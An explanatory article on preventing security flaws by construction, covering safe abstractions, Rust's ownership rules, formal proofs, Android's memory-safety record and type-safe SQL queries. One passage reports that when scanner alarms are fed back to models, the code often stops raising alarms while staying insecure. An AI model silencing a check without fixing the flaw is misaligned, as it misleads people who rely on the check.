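# Removing vulnerability classes by construction instead of checking generated code

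## What does it mean to remove a class of vulnerability?

Removing a class of vulnerability by construction means writing software in a language, library or runtime in which one kind of security mistake cannot occur. The more common approach is to look for mistakes after the code is written, using human review, tests or a scanner (a tool that searches finished code for patterns or data flows that suggest a weakness). Both approaches are much older than language models, but the choice between them has become more pressing now that models write a growing share of code, faster than people can read it. Much of that code is insecure. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families and found that newer releases write secure code more often, but that every family still produces working code more often than code that is both working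 and secure.

A vulnerability class is the set of all weaknesses that share one underlying mistake, in whatever program they occur. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the standard catalogue of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and a class usually corresponds to one of its numbered entries. In SQL injection (CWE-89), text from an outsider ends up inside a database command and changes what the command does. In cross-site scripting (CWE-79), the outsider's text runs as script in somebody else's web page. In an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), a program reads memory past the end of a buffer.

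In *Safe Coding* (2025), Google security engineer Christoph Kern sets out what removing a whole class of vulnerability requires. He calls a program safe with regard to a chosen set of erroneous behaviours if no possible execution exhibits any of them, even when an attacker picks the inputs. Tests cannot establish this because they sample only some executions, and neither can fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs. The definition also covers only the chosen behaviours, so a program with no SQL injection may still show one customer's invoice to another.

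### Risky operations and safe abstractions

Many vulnerability classes come from operations that are safe only under a certain condition. Kern calls this condition a safety precondition, which must be true of the program's state immediately before the operation runs, or the operation may misbehave. Reading `a[i]` requires that `i` be within the bounds of the array. Following a pointer requires that it lead to memory that is still allocated. Sending a string to a database as a query requires that no untrusted person wrote any of its commands. Kern calls an operation "risky" if the programmer is responsible for ensuring its precondition, and prefers the word to the more usual "unsafe" because the operation does no harm as long as the programmer gets the condition right.

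Using an operation safely is hard because the relevant facts are often far away in the code. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), an earlier article by Kern, describes a developer who fixes a memory leak in a large C++ program by adding a statement that frees some objects. The new line looks fine on its own. But code in another part of the program, which the developer did not change and may never have read, later uses those objects, so the fix creates a memory-safety bug.

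Risk also spreads from an operation to whatever calls it. *Safe Coding* gives the example of a function called `getWidgetsBy` that pastes its argument into a SQL query and runs the query. The function inherits the query's precondition that the argument must not contain untrusted text, but its signature shows an ordinary string. If the program calls `getWidgetsBy` in a hundred places, developers have to remember the precondition at each one.

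A safe abstraction stops this spread. It is a module that ensures the preconditions of every risky operation inside it, and whose public functions put no such preconditions on their callers. The simplest way to build one is to test each precondition immediately before the operation. Java, Go and Rust compare an array index with the array's length and raise an error if the index is out of range. The programmer's mistake remains, but it now causes an error or a crash instead of a read of arbitrary memory. Kern describes this as downgrading a safety precondition to an ordinary functional one. Whether a crash is tolerable depends on the application. On a web server it may lose one request, but in an embedded controller it may do much more harm. Where a crash is not tolerable, the designers still have to deal with a different class of failure.

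Some conditions can't be checked at the point of use. A string doesn't record who wrote it, for example, so a database library can't tell a developer's query from an attacker's. In such cases the designer can make the condition a type invariant, which is a property that holds for every value of a type throughout that value's life. Rust's growable array, `Vec`, shows how this works. In Kern's simplified version, a `Vec` contains a raw pointer to a block of memory and a length, and the invariant is that the block is allocated, is large enough for that many elements, and contains a valid value in each place. The constructor establishes the invariant when it allocates the block, and every method preserves it. Because the pointer is a private field, the compiler rejects any outside code that tries to redirect it or free the block. The indexing method therefore only has to compare the index with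 the length before following the pointer, since the invariant guarantees the other conditions. A type such as Google's `TrustedSqlString` applies the same technique to queries by accepting only text from trusted sources, such as the program's own source code.

### From safe parts to a safe program

Kern's main argument is compositional, which is to say that it derives a fact about the whole program from facts about its parts and about how they fit together. It has three premises:

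1. Every risky operation sits inside a safe abstraction. The abstraction's author has shown that the operation's precondition always holds, given well-typed callers and given the invariants of the types in the abstraction's public functions.
2. The rest of the program, normally the great bulk of it, contains no risky operations.
3. The type checker has verified the places where the parts meet, so that every value has its declared type and no code reaches into another module's private fields.

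It follows that no run of the program exhibits the class. To see why, imagine a run that does go wrong, and look for the first moment at which either a risky operation executes with its precondition false or a value loses its type's invariant. The operation cannot be in application code, which has none. If it is inside a safe abstraction, then the author's reasoning covers it, unless some invariant had already failed, and this was supposed to be the first failure. A lost invariant is no easier to explain. Outside code cannot touch the private fields, and the module's own methods preserve the invariant. There is no first failure, so there is no failure at all. (Kern adds one assumption, that the risky code inside one abstraction leaves the internals of the others alone. Raw pointer arithmetic could break it.)

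The reasoning comes from formal verification, where the usual notation is the Hoare triple {P} S {Q}, meaning that if P holds before statement S runs, then Q holds afterwards. Take a function f(x, y) that performs some steps s₁, …, sₙ and then a risky operation whose precondition is R(x, y). If f demands P(x) and Q(y) from its callers, its author has to prove

{P(x) ∧ Q(y)} s₁; …; sₙ {R(x, y)}

This proof covers only the body of f. The greater burden falls on f's callers, since each must now show that P(x) and Q(y) hold, and may have to require the same of its own callers. Kern removes both requirements. The designer declares a type W that wraps x and has P as its invariant, and f accepts a W instead of a bare x. The other condition, Q(y), is now tested inside f. The body of f still needs the same proof, but a caller only has to show that the argument is a W, which type checkers routinely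 verify.

Keeping risky operations out of application code also requires a tool. In Rust, the compiler accepts risky operations only inside a block marked `unsafe`. In other languages, a small check in the build can reject any call to the raw database function from a module that is not on an approved list. Experts review each module before adding it to the list.

The guarantee holds only if the trusted base is correct, meaning the compiler, the runtime, the libraries and the reviewed modules. Kern acknowledges that this base is imperfect. Real programs get a somewhat weaker guarantee than the theorem states because reviewers mostly argue for a module's safety informally, some production languages have type systems with known holes, and the scheme is meant for authors who make honest mistakes, not for hostile ones.

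### Is a type checker just another scanner?

Removing a vulnerability class by construction can still involve checking generated code. A type checker reads a finished program and passes or fails it, even when a language model wrote the program. It differs from other checks in what a pass establishes.

A check is sound for a class if no program it accepts contains a weakness of that class. A sound checker has to reject whatever it cannot show to be safe, including some safe programs. Suppose a developer lets users choose the column by which to sort a table, compares their choice with a list of permitted names, and pastes it into the query. This code is safe, but a checker that accepts only developer-written text rejects it, so the developer has to write it another way, for instance by looking up a fixed fragment for each permitted name. A scanner instead reports code that matches its rules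 for bad patterns and accepts everything else, including mistakes for which nobody has written a rule. Scanners work this way because, as Kern notes, static analysis of large, complex codebases is often hard to make both sound and precise, and a tool that flagged everything it could not prove safe would overwhelm its users with alarms.

No tool can avoid both errors for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what programs compute, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others lack it. For vulnerabilities, the same conclusion follows directly from the halting problem, Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it eventually stops. Given any program M, one can write a new program that first simulates M, sealed off so that M has no outside effects,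 and then, if M finishes, runs a query supplied by an attacker. The new program has an exploitable SQL injection flaw if and only if M halts. A tool that was always right about SQL injection could therefore tell whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

So any tool that always returns an answer is wrong about some programs, and its designers can only choose whether it errs by missing vulnerabilities or by flagging safe programs. But the theorem applies to the behaviour of programs, whereas a call to the raw query function is part of their text, and a simple tool can find such calls reliably in a statically typed language. The theorem is also about all programs, while a development team needs only a checker that accepts some convenient version of each program it wants to write. Safe Coding relies on both of these limits. Whether an attacker's text can ever reach a given query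 is undecidable in general, but it is easy to check whether a module contains a raw query and whether an argument has the right type. If every module passes these checks, an attacker's text can't reach the query.

### How much scanners miss

De Moura and colleagues cite two very different figures from earlier benchmarks for what scanners miss in model-written code. The lower one comes from *SecurityEval Dataset*, for which Siddiq and Santos (2022) assembled 130 Python prompts, each designed around one CWE, and gave them to GitHub Copilot. Reading the output by hand, they found the targeted weakness in 96 samples (73.84%). CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis engine, reported it in 24 (18.46%), and Bandit, a simpler scanner for Python, in 14. Even if all 24 CodeQL reports were correct, the tool caught only a quarter of the flaws, although 36 of the prompts were derived from examples in CodeQL's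 own documentation.

The higher figure comes from Meta's *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), which built a detector with 189 rules for 50 CWEs and tested it against hand labels on 50 model completions per language. The detector flagged 79% of the insecure completions (its recall), and 96% of its flags were correct (its precision). But the test favoured the detector, because the team made the prompts by running the same detector over open-source code and asking models to reproduce the code around each hit. This steers the models towards flaws the rules already describe.

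Both figures are dated, since they come from the Copilot of 2022 and models of the Llama 2 and GPT-4 generation. Measurements from 2026 vary just as widely and suggest why. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit over Python code from three models and compared the flags with independent evidence of insecurity. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with its own security tests, the scanners flagged between 4.2% and 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. On BaxBench, which attacks complete web backends with real exploits, Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had written. Recall rose to between 80% and 94% on RiskyPy, which includes a task only if a scanner flagged a model's solution to it. Recall is high where scanners helped choose the test material, which probably explains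 the 79% as well.

Hand labels on newer code give results in between. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers check 1,080 samples from GPT-4o, of which 39% contained the weakness under test. CodeQL caught 34% of the flaws and Semgrep caught 54%. The totals hid Semgrep's errors, because it passed 60% of the samples and the reviewers passed 61%, but the two agreed on only 65% of individual samples. Using both tools helped little, since 30% of the flaws were caught by both and the combined total was only about 58%.

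Part of the shortfall comes from missing rules. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL covers only some of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness types. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had a language model attack 654 Python samples that Bandit and Semgrep had both passed. The model produced at least partial evidence of an exploit in 95 of them (14.53%). The classes that neither scanner ever flagged included predictable random numbers (CWE-338) and weak password hashing (CWE-916). The samples came from collections of deliberately risky code, so the 14.53% is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary software.

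Feeding the scanner's findings back to the model until the alarms stop does not reliably make the code secure. Lunghi and colleagues tried several versions of this on RiskyPy. The share of working programs without alarms rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that was working and actually secure rose significantly in only two. This can happen when the check is unsound, because the model can make the alarm disappear and leave the flaw. Code that passes a check that is sound for the class does not contain the flaw.

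Language models can also review code, and they can reason about flaws that no rule describes. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed. On the 40 pull requests that had introduced a flaw, GPT-5.5 did best after some prompt tuning, scoring 57% (confidence interval 42% to 72%). On 49 repository snapshots, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, scoring 69%. These are small samples from one company. *GitHub’s Copilot Code Review* found that Copilot's reviewer frequently missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting and commented mostly on style and typing errors. Stronger models will presumably find more flaws, but a clean review will still not show that the code is free of them.

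Suppose an application makes 10,000 risky calls, and the people or models that wrote it got 5% of them wrong. A scanner with 79% recall would find 395 of the 500 flaws and leave 105 in place. The numbers in the table are only illustrations, because the 5% is invented and the studies measured recall per sample, not per call.

| Recall figure | Source | Undetected flaws out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | Bhatt and colleagues, Meta's detector | 105 |
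| 54% | Firouzi and Ghafari, Semgrep | 230 |
| 34% | Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL | 330 |
| 32.4% | Lunghi and colleagues, Semgrep on BaxBench | 338 |
| 4.2–5.6% | Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | 472–479 |

Suppose the same 10,000 calls go through a safe abstraction instead. The application code then contains no risky calls, so developers have no preconditions to get wrong there, and the code has no flaws of this class whatever their error rate. Another 10,000 calls would add another 105 flaws to the first program and none to the second. The remaining risk is in the abstraction itself, where a single mistake would expose every caller. But the abstraction is one module, which experts can review closely and repair for all callers at once. In Kern's experience, most defects came from application developers who made a subtle mistake when using a risky operation directly, rather than from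 well-vetted modules of this kind.

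## How do memory-safe languages prevent memory corruption?

Memory-safe languages apply safe abstractions to the basic operations of reading, writing and freeing memory. In C and C++, application code performs these operations directly, so almost any line can contain a memory error. Java, Go, Python and Rust move them into the compiler, the runtime and a set of library types. Ordinary code can't perform them directly unless it uses an escape hatch, a feature that turns off the memory-safety guarantee locally.

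### Spatial and temporal errors

A program stores many objects side by side in a long row of numbered bytes. A spatial error is an access outside the intended object, such as reading the eleventh element of a ten-element array. A temporal error is an access at the wrong time, most often after the program has freed the object ("use after free"). The allocator, the code that assigns memory, may have already reused those bytes for something else.

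Both errors can let an attacker run code, because programs store the addresses of code in the same memory as their data. Suppose a program reserves 100 bytes for an image's title and copies in 150 bytes from a file. The last 50 bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory. If they overwrite a pointer to a function that the program later calls, whoever wrote the file can choose the address the program jumps to.

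In a use after free, a program frees an object but keeps a pointer to it. The attacker then sends data the same size as the object, and the allocator places it in the freed block. When the program next calls a function through the old pointer, it takes the function's address from the attacker's data. Erroneous reads can also disclose passwords, keys or addresses that help with a later attack.

Android's November 2026 update fixed a spatial error of this kind. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), the most severe flaw was an out-of-bounds write in `FrameDecoder.cpp`, C++ code that makes preview images for videos and photos. It could let an attacker run code remotely without the user tapping anything. According to Centrum.cz's *Google opravil v Androidu přes 200 bezpečnostních děr najednou* (2026), Google's fix adds checks on the image's dimensions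 and a check before the program converts a signed integer to an unsigned one. On a 64-bit machine, that conversion turns −1 into 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, so a negative dimension can become an enormous size.

### How a compiler can delete a safety check

Careful checking by hand is not always enough in C, because a compiler may assume that certain errors never happen and optimise the program on that basis. The C standard places no requirements on a program that commits these errors, and calls the result undefined behaviour. It lists more than 200 cases, including an array index out of range, the use of an object outside its lifetime, and signed integer overflow, such as when a sum is too large for its type.

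Kern shows what can follow, using a function that adds two numbers and treats the sum as an array index. With the names simplified, it looks like this:

```c
int a[42];

int read_at(int start, int offset) {
    if (start < 0 || offset < 0) return -1;
    int i = start + offset;
    if (i < 0)   return -1;   // the compiler deletes this test
    if (i >= 42) return -1;
    return a[i];
}
```

Suppose the program calls `read_at(2147483647, 2)`. The first argument is the largest value a 32-bit `int` can hold. Neither argument is negative, so both pass the first test. On ordinary hardware the sum wraps round to −2,147,483,647. The programmer expected the test `i < 0` to catch this, but the compiler may assume that signed addition never overflows, so it treats the sum of two non-negative numbers as non-negative and removes the test as redundant. The last test passes because a negative number is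 less than 42, and the program reads memory 8,589,934,588 bytes before the start of the array (2,147,483,647 elements of four bytes each).

Kern compiled the example with version 14.2 of the GCC compiler and found that the test was missing from the machine code. GCC had evaluated the call during compilation and reduced it to a single read from that fixed, wrong address. Clang, another widely used compiler, produced similar code. A reviewer would see a check in the source that the running program does not contain. A correct version tests `offset > INT_MAX - start` before adding. The subtraction cannot overflow because `start` is not negative.

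Memory-safe languages define the result of integer overflow. Java's integers wrap around, while Rust stops the program in debug builds and wraps by default in release builds. Overflow can still produce a wrong number, but the language checks array accesses separately, and the compiler may remove a check only if it can prove that the index is in range.

### Bounds checks

An array in C is little more than the address of its first element, so there is no stored length to compare an index with. Memory-safe languages store the length with the data. Kern's simplified `Vec`, written out in code and slightly rearranged, shows how the check works:

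```rust
pub struct Vec<T> {
    buf: *const T,   // private pointer to the elements
    len: usize,      // private count of the elements
}

impl<T> Vec<T> {
    pub fn index(&self, i: usize) -> &T {
        if i >= self.len { panic!("out of bounds") }
        unsafe { &*self.buf.add(i) }
    }
}
```

If a `Vec` holds three four-byte numbers starting at address 1000, `index(2)` compares 2 with 3, adds eight bytes to the pointer, and returns a reference to address 1008. `index(7)` fails the comparison and panics, Rust's term for stopping with an error, before it touches any memory. One comparison is enough because the index is a `usize`, an unsigned type that cannot be negative. The length has to be private as well as the pointer, because if application code could set `len` to 10, `index(7)` would pass the comparison and read memory that belongs to something else.

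The check thus makes a valid index a requirement for correct behavior instead of memory safety. Kern describes three outcomes that a designer can choose for a bad index. The program can abort, it can raise an exception or panic that other code can catch and recover from, or the method can return an error value for the caller to handle, as Rust's `get` does when it returns `None`. An attacker may still be able to interrupt a service by triggering an abort, exception or panic. For embedded systems that must never stop, some tools prove during compilation that the failing branch can never run.

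Each check adds a comparison, but Kern considers the overhead often negligible in practice. Compilers can remove a check when they can prove that the index is in range, as in a loop that runs from zero to the array's length.

### Garbage collection and reference counting

A bounds check cannot catch a use after free, because the length of a block of memory does not show whether the block still belongs to the same object. Another part of the program may hold a copy of the pointer and use it to free the block.

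Languages with garbage collection, such as Java and Go, prevent use-after-free errors by giving the programmer no operation that frees memory. Instead, the runtime periodically starts from the variables that running functions can use, follows every reference it finds, marks each object it reaches, and frees the rest. The program therefore never holds a usable reference to freed memory. The collector needs processor time and spare memory, and it may pause the program. These demands are acceptable in most applications but often not in operating system kernels or device firmware.

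Reference counting frees each object as soon as the last pointer to it disappears. Rust's `Rc<T>` type stores a counter beside the value. Creating the first pointer sets the counter to one, copying a pointer adds one, and destroying a pointer subtracts one and frees the memory if the counter reaches zero. The type invariant is that the counter equals the number of live pointers, so the memory remains allocated while any pointer exists. Two objects that point to each other can keep both counters above zero forever, which wastes memory but does not corrupt it.

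### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

Rust normally uses neither method. Instead, the compiler determines where to free memory. *A Hybrid Approach to Semi-automated Rust Verification* (2024) attributes much of Rust's success to memory safety without a garbage collector.

Every value in Rust has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Assigning the value to another variable or passing it to a function normally moves ownership, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old variable. Two parts of a program therefore can't both free the same value.

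Code can also borrow a value through a reference, without owning it. At any moment a value may have either any number of shared references, which ordinarily permit only reading, or a single mutable reference, which permits changes, but not both. Each reference has a lifetime, the part of the program in which code may use it, and the compiler checks that the value stays in place throughout that lifetime.

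These rules stop a mistake that is easy to make in C++:

```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];      // a shared reference into v
v.push(4);              // needs a mutable reference to v
println!("{first}");    // uses the shared reference again
```

The vector starts with room for exactly three numbers. To add a fourth, `push` allocates a larger block, moves the numbers there and frees the old block. `first` would still point to the old block, so the last line would read freed memory. The equivalent C++ program compiles, but the Rust compiler reports an error. The last line uses `first`, so the shared reference must remain valid from the second line to the fourth. The call to `push` comes between them and needs a mutable reference to the same vector. The program compiles if the programmer deletes the last line, because the shared reference is then no longer in use when `push`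 runs.

The compiler can find this error without examining the code inside `Vec`. The full signature of the indexing method is `fn index<'a>(&'a self, i: usize) -> &'a T`. The label `'a` stands for a lifetime, and its two uses tie the returned reference to the borrow of the vector. The compiler checks the method's body against this signature once, and then checks each caller against the signature alone.

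Like any sound check, this one rejects some safe programs. The compiler gives the same error even when the vector has spare room and `push` would not move anything. Here the programmer can copy the number out with `let first = v[0];`, but some data structures are harder to rewrite. In a doubly linked list, both neighbours point to each element, so it has no obvious single owner. Rust's own `LinkedList` uses raw pointers inside `unsafe` blocks and presents a safe interface to the rest of the program.

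### Data races

A data race occurs when two parts of a program that run at the same time, called threads, access the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. If two threads each read a counter at 5 and add one, both may write 6, and the program loses an increment. In C and C++, a data race is undefined behaviour.

Safe Rust excludes data races, as Cook, Delmas and colleagues note in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026). An ordinary write needs a mutable reference, and two threads can't hold mutable references to the same value at once. Threads can share changing data by putting it in a `Mutex`, a lock that gives one thread at a time access to its contents. The compiler also tracks which types are safe to pass between threads. It rejects sending an `Rc` to another thread, for example, because two threads could update its counter at once and leave it wrong.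 It allows `Arc`, a similar type with a thread-safe counter, if the contents are also safe to share.

Most other memory-safe languages allow data races. In Java, a race can produce stale or inconsistent values but cannot corrupt memory. Go's guarantee is weaker. A slice, Go's usual array type, holds a pointer and a length in separate fields, so a thread that reads a slice while another thread replaces it may combine the old pointer with the new length. The bounds check then uses the wrong limit. Swift 6 can reject data races during compilation, as Rust does. None of these languages prevents races in an application's logic, such as two withdrawals that each check the balance before either one reduces it.

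### What researchers have proved about Rust

Rust's rules protect a program only if the rules are correct and the `unsafe` code in the program's libraries respects them. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first formal, machine-checked proof that this holds for a realistic subset of the language.

Proofs that a type system is sound usually show that a well-typed program can always take its next step and remains well-typed afterwards. That method fails for Rust because the code inside `unsafe` blocks does not obey the typing rules of safe Rust, as *Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (2022) explains. Jung and colleagues instead used Iris, a logic for reasoning about which part of a program owns which memory, to define the meaning of each type as a statement about memory. A value has a type if this statement is true of it, however the code produced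 the value.

The proof then has three steps. The first shows that every typing rule of safe Rust is true under these definitions. The second shows that a program which satisfies the definitions never reaches undefined behaviour. The third takes each library that contains `unsafe` code and shows that its functions behave as their signatures specify. Together, the steps show that a safe program has no undefined behaviour if every `unsafe` library it uses has passed the third step. Someone who writes a new library has to prove only that library correct, as in Kern's compositional argument, which this proof makes fully formal.

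The theorem is about λRust, a small language close to one of the Rust compiler's internal representations. λRust leaves out parts of real Rust, including traits (Rust's form of interfaces) and the weaker kinds of atomic memory access that fast concurrent code relies on. The proof covers versions of the libraries written in λRust, not the source code that ships with the compiler. The theorem also assumes that the compiler translates programs correctly.

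In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a language-model agent called Aria reproduced part of RustBelt. It received RustBelt's statements about eight library types, including `Vec`, `Rc`, `Arc` and `Mutex`, with the proofs removed. Aria proved all 217 statements, 73% of them at the first attempt, and Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, accepted every proof. The original proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. The new proofs are still valid because Coq checked them, but the result is weaker evidence of how Aria would do on unfamiliar libraries.

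Verifying the real standard library is a much larger job because it contains about 34,000 functions. Some 7,500 are `unsafe`, and another 3,000 are safe to call but contain `unsafe` code. Cook and colleagues report that developers found more than 74 soundness bugs in three years. In November 2024 their project began offering rewards for proofs, and it now runs four verification tools on the code.

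Most of the results come from a tool named Kani. A unit test calls a function with particular inputs, but Kani uses symbolic values that stand for every possible input. It follows each path through the code and looks for out-of-bounds accesses, invalid pointers, uninitialised memory and a few other errors. If a loop might run longer than Kani's limit, Kani reports a failure. The team generated 16,748 of these checks automatically, and 11,970 succeeded. Some of the functions also had a contract, a formal statement of what the function requires and ensures.

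| Kind of function | Verified automatically | Of these, with a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, no `unsafe` code of its own | 10,194 | 67 |
| Safe, with `unsafe` code inside | 970 | 44 |
| `unsafe` | 806 | 184 |

Contributors wrote another 694 proofs against contracts by hand, bringing the total with contracts to 989. The figure of 11,970 is harder to interpret. Among the `unsafe` functions, 622 passed without any contract, and Cook and colleagues point out that some may have passed only because Kani does not check for the error that makes them risky. Kani does not detect data races, violations of Rust's rules about overlapping references, or library code that breaks type invariants, such as the rule that a `Vec` never holds more elements than it has room for. The automatic tool skipped 9,635 functions because they work for many types at once, as most of `Vec`'s functions do.

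A few proofs go further. Contributors used VeriFast, a tool based on the same family of logics as Iris, to verify 19 functions of `LinkedList` for lists of any length. They showed that no well-typed caller can make these functions misbehave, which is RustBelt's third step applied to real source code. However, VeriFast does not yet check all the rules about overlapping references. Nobody has yet completed the project's challenges on `Arc` and on atomic types.

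The conditions can be difficult to state. Cook and colleagues credit Le Blanc and Lam (2025), who study the project independently in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library*, with identifying one such problem. In Rust, creating an invalid reference is undefined behaviour, even if the program never uses the reference. A function can therefore trigger undefined behaviour partway through, before the tool reaches the condition it checks at the end.

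The project has found mistakes in documentation and missing `unsafe` labels, but no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues take this as evidence that Rust's existing tests work well. The evidence is weaker for code the tools could not handle, including much of the concurrent code.

### Android's record

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. In that year, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android vulnerabilities. Kern reports that the share had fallen to 24% by 2024, although most existing code was still C and C++. Vander Stoep (2025) puts the share below 20% for 2025 in *Rust in Android*. He published that figure in November 2025 but expected it to change little.

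The number of memory-safety flaws fell as well, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). That is a drop of more than three quarters. Part of the fall in their share may still come from a rise in other kinds of flaw. If these counts cover the same vulnerabilities as the percentages, and the 2024 count was close to 50, other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 160 in 2024.

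Vander Stoep also reports that the team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code that they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The two rates differ by a factor of 5,000, which he describes as more than a thousandfold.

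A rate based on one flaw is uncertain. If flaws occur independently, finding one is compatible (at 95% confidence) with an expected number as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. The C and C++ rate would still be about 900 times higher.

The comparison can't control for several other differences. Researchers and attackers have had many more years to search the C and C++ code, and may search it harder because they expect to find vulnerabilities. The Rust code is newer, and its developers could learn from earlier designs. The team also chose which components to write in Rust, so the two bodies of code do different jobs. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Android's own developers when measuring review times and rollbacks, but he doesn't describe any such matching for vulnerability density.

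These differences could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. If Rust were as prone to memory errors as C and C++, its 5 million lines would contain about 5,000 such flaws, and the team would have had to miss all but one of them. How much lower Rust's rate is remains much less certain than the fact that it is lower.

Google has also started to use Rust in firmware. In April 2026, Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* described a new Rust component in the Pixel 10's modem that parses Domain Name System (DNS) replies, which may come from an attacker. The rest of the modem's firmware, tens of megabytes, is still mostly in memory-unsafe languages, and the Rust parser calls existing C functions to store its results. The post gives no vulnerability rate.

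## How do parameterized queries prevent SQL injection?

A parameterized query separates the text of a database command from the values users supply, so the database never interprets those values as part of the command. Memory-safe languages can handle their risky operations in the compiler and runtime, but SQL needs a different approach because it is a separate language and the application's compiler treats a query only as a string.

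### How input changes the parse tree

Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), describe an online shop with a page that lists a customer's saved credit cards of one type. With the names shortened, the program builds its query like this:

```java
query = "SELECT card FROM accounts WHERE name='" + name + "' AND type=" + type;
```

Before a database runs a query, it turns the text into a parse tree, which records how the parts fit together. The tree for the condition after `WHERE` depends on what the user sends as the card type:

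```
type is "2"              type is "2 OR 1=1"

AND                      OR
├── name = 'John'        ├── AND
└── type = 2             │   ├── name = 'John'
                         │   └── type = 2
                         └── 1 = 1
```

SQL groups `AND` more tightly than `OR`, so the attacker's `OR` becomes the top of the tree. Since 1 = 1 is true for every row, the page shows every customer's card numbers. The shop's code doubled each single quote in the input, which stops users from ending a quoted string early. This did not block the attack, because the card type is a number with no quotes around it and the attacker's input contains no quotes.

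Su and Wassermann use the tree to define injection. In the normal query, each input has its own node, which covers only that input. In the attack, the input supplies `2`, `OR` and `1 = 1`, and the only node that covers all three is the root, which also covers the condition on the name. They count a query as an attack if it parses but some input has no node of its own, or has a node of a type the programmer did not permit. Their tool, SQLCHECK, puts markers around every input, tracks them through the program, and parses each finished query before it reaches the database. It made no errors on their test data and took about 3 milliseconds per query.

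### What the driver and the server do

Parameters give each input its own node without any tracking. The developer writes a placeholder wherever a value belongs:

```go
db.Query("SELECT card FROM accounts WHERE name = ? AND type = ?", name, cardType)
```

The database driver, the library that connects the program to the server, then runs this as a prepared statement:

1. The driver sends the text, with the question marks still in it.
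2. The server parses the text, looks up the tables and columns, and keeps the result. Each question mark is a single leaf of the tree.
3. The driver sends the values separately.
4. The server puts each value in its leaf and runs the query.

The server finishes building the query's parse tree before any value arrives. If `cardType` is `2 OR 1=1`, the server treats the whole string as one value to compare with a numeric column, so the `OR` does not become part of the query. PostgreSQL rejects the string as an invalid number, while MySQL may use the leading 2 and ignore the rest.

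Go's *Avoiding SQL injection risk* describes this separation of SQL text and values for the language's standard database package. Some drivers only imitate it by quoting the values, inserting them into the SQL text, and sending the server one complete command. The guarantee then depends on the driver's quoting code, which becomes part of the trusted base.

### Why a parameterized API is not enough

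The `Query` function takes any string as its first argument, so this also compiles:

```go
db.Query("SELECT card FROM accounts WHERE type = " + cardType)
```

Preparing a statement doesn't prevent injection if the program has already concatenated user input into the query string. Nothing in the string marks which part came from the user, so the server parses the attacker's text along with the rest. For this reason, the Java coding rules of the SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, include a `PreparedStatement` built this way among their examples of noncompliant code.

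Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) argues that telling developers always to use parameters does not scale, because the team has to teach the rule to every developer and reviewers have to check every query. In the book's example of a single lapse, a password-reset form pastes a secret token into an `UPDATE` command. An attacker sends `' or username='admin` as the token, and the command changes the administrator's password. Language models learn from code that contains both parameterized queries and queries with input pasted in, so they can produce either.

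### A type for trusted queries

Google solved this by changing the type that the query function accepts. The original precondition, that the query was constructed safely, is too vague for a compiler to check. Google replaced it with a stricter one, that the query consists only of text that developers wrote, such as string literals in the source code. This is the type invariant of `TrustedSqlString`.

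*safesql*, a package that Google published for Go, shows how a library can enforce the invariant. In simplified form:

```go
package safesql

type stringConstant string                 // private type
type TrustedSQLString struct{ s string }   // private field

func New(text stringConstant) TrustedSQLString {
    return TrustedSQLString{string(text)}
}
```

An application then calls `New` to make a query:

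```go
safesql.New("SELECT card FROM accounts WHERE type = ?")          // compiles
safesql.New("SELECT card FROM accounts WHERE type = " + input)   // does not compile
```

Go hides names that begin with a lower-case letter from other packages, so application code cannot write the conversion `stringConstant(input)`. But the compiler gives a string literal whatever string type the context requires, so the literal in the first call becomes a `stringConstant` automatically. The variable `input` already has the type `string`, and joining it to a literal produces another `string`, which `New` does not accept.

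The package can also join trusted strings and split them. Kern notes that the safety of the type rests on a simple induction, which runs over the number of steps that built a string:

- **Base case.** `New` accepts only constants, so its result contains only developers' text. A variable that the program declares but never fills holds an empty string, which contains no outside text either.
- **Inductive step.** If two strings contain only developers' text, so does the string that results from joining them. If one string does, so does every piece of it.
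- **No other route.** The field `s` is private, so other packages cannot fill it or change it.

The *safesql* function `NewFromUint64` needs a separate safety justification because it turns an unsigned integer, which may come from a user, into trusted text. The result contains only digits, so it can change a number in the query but can't add an operator or close a quoted string.

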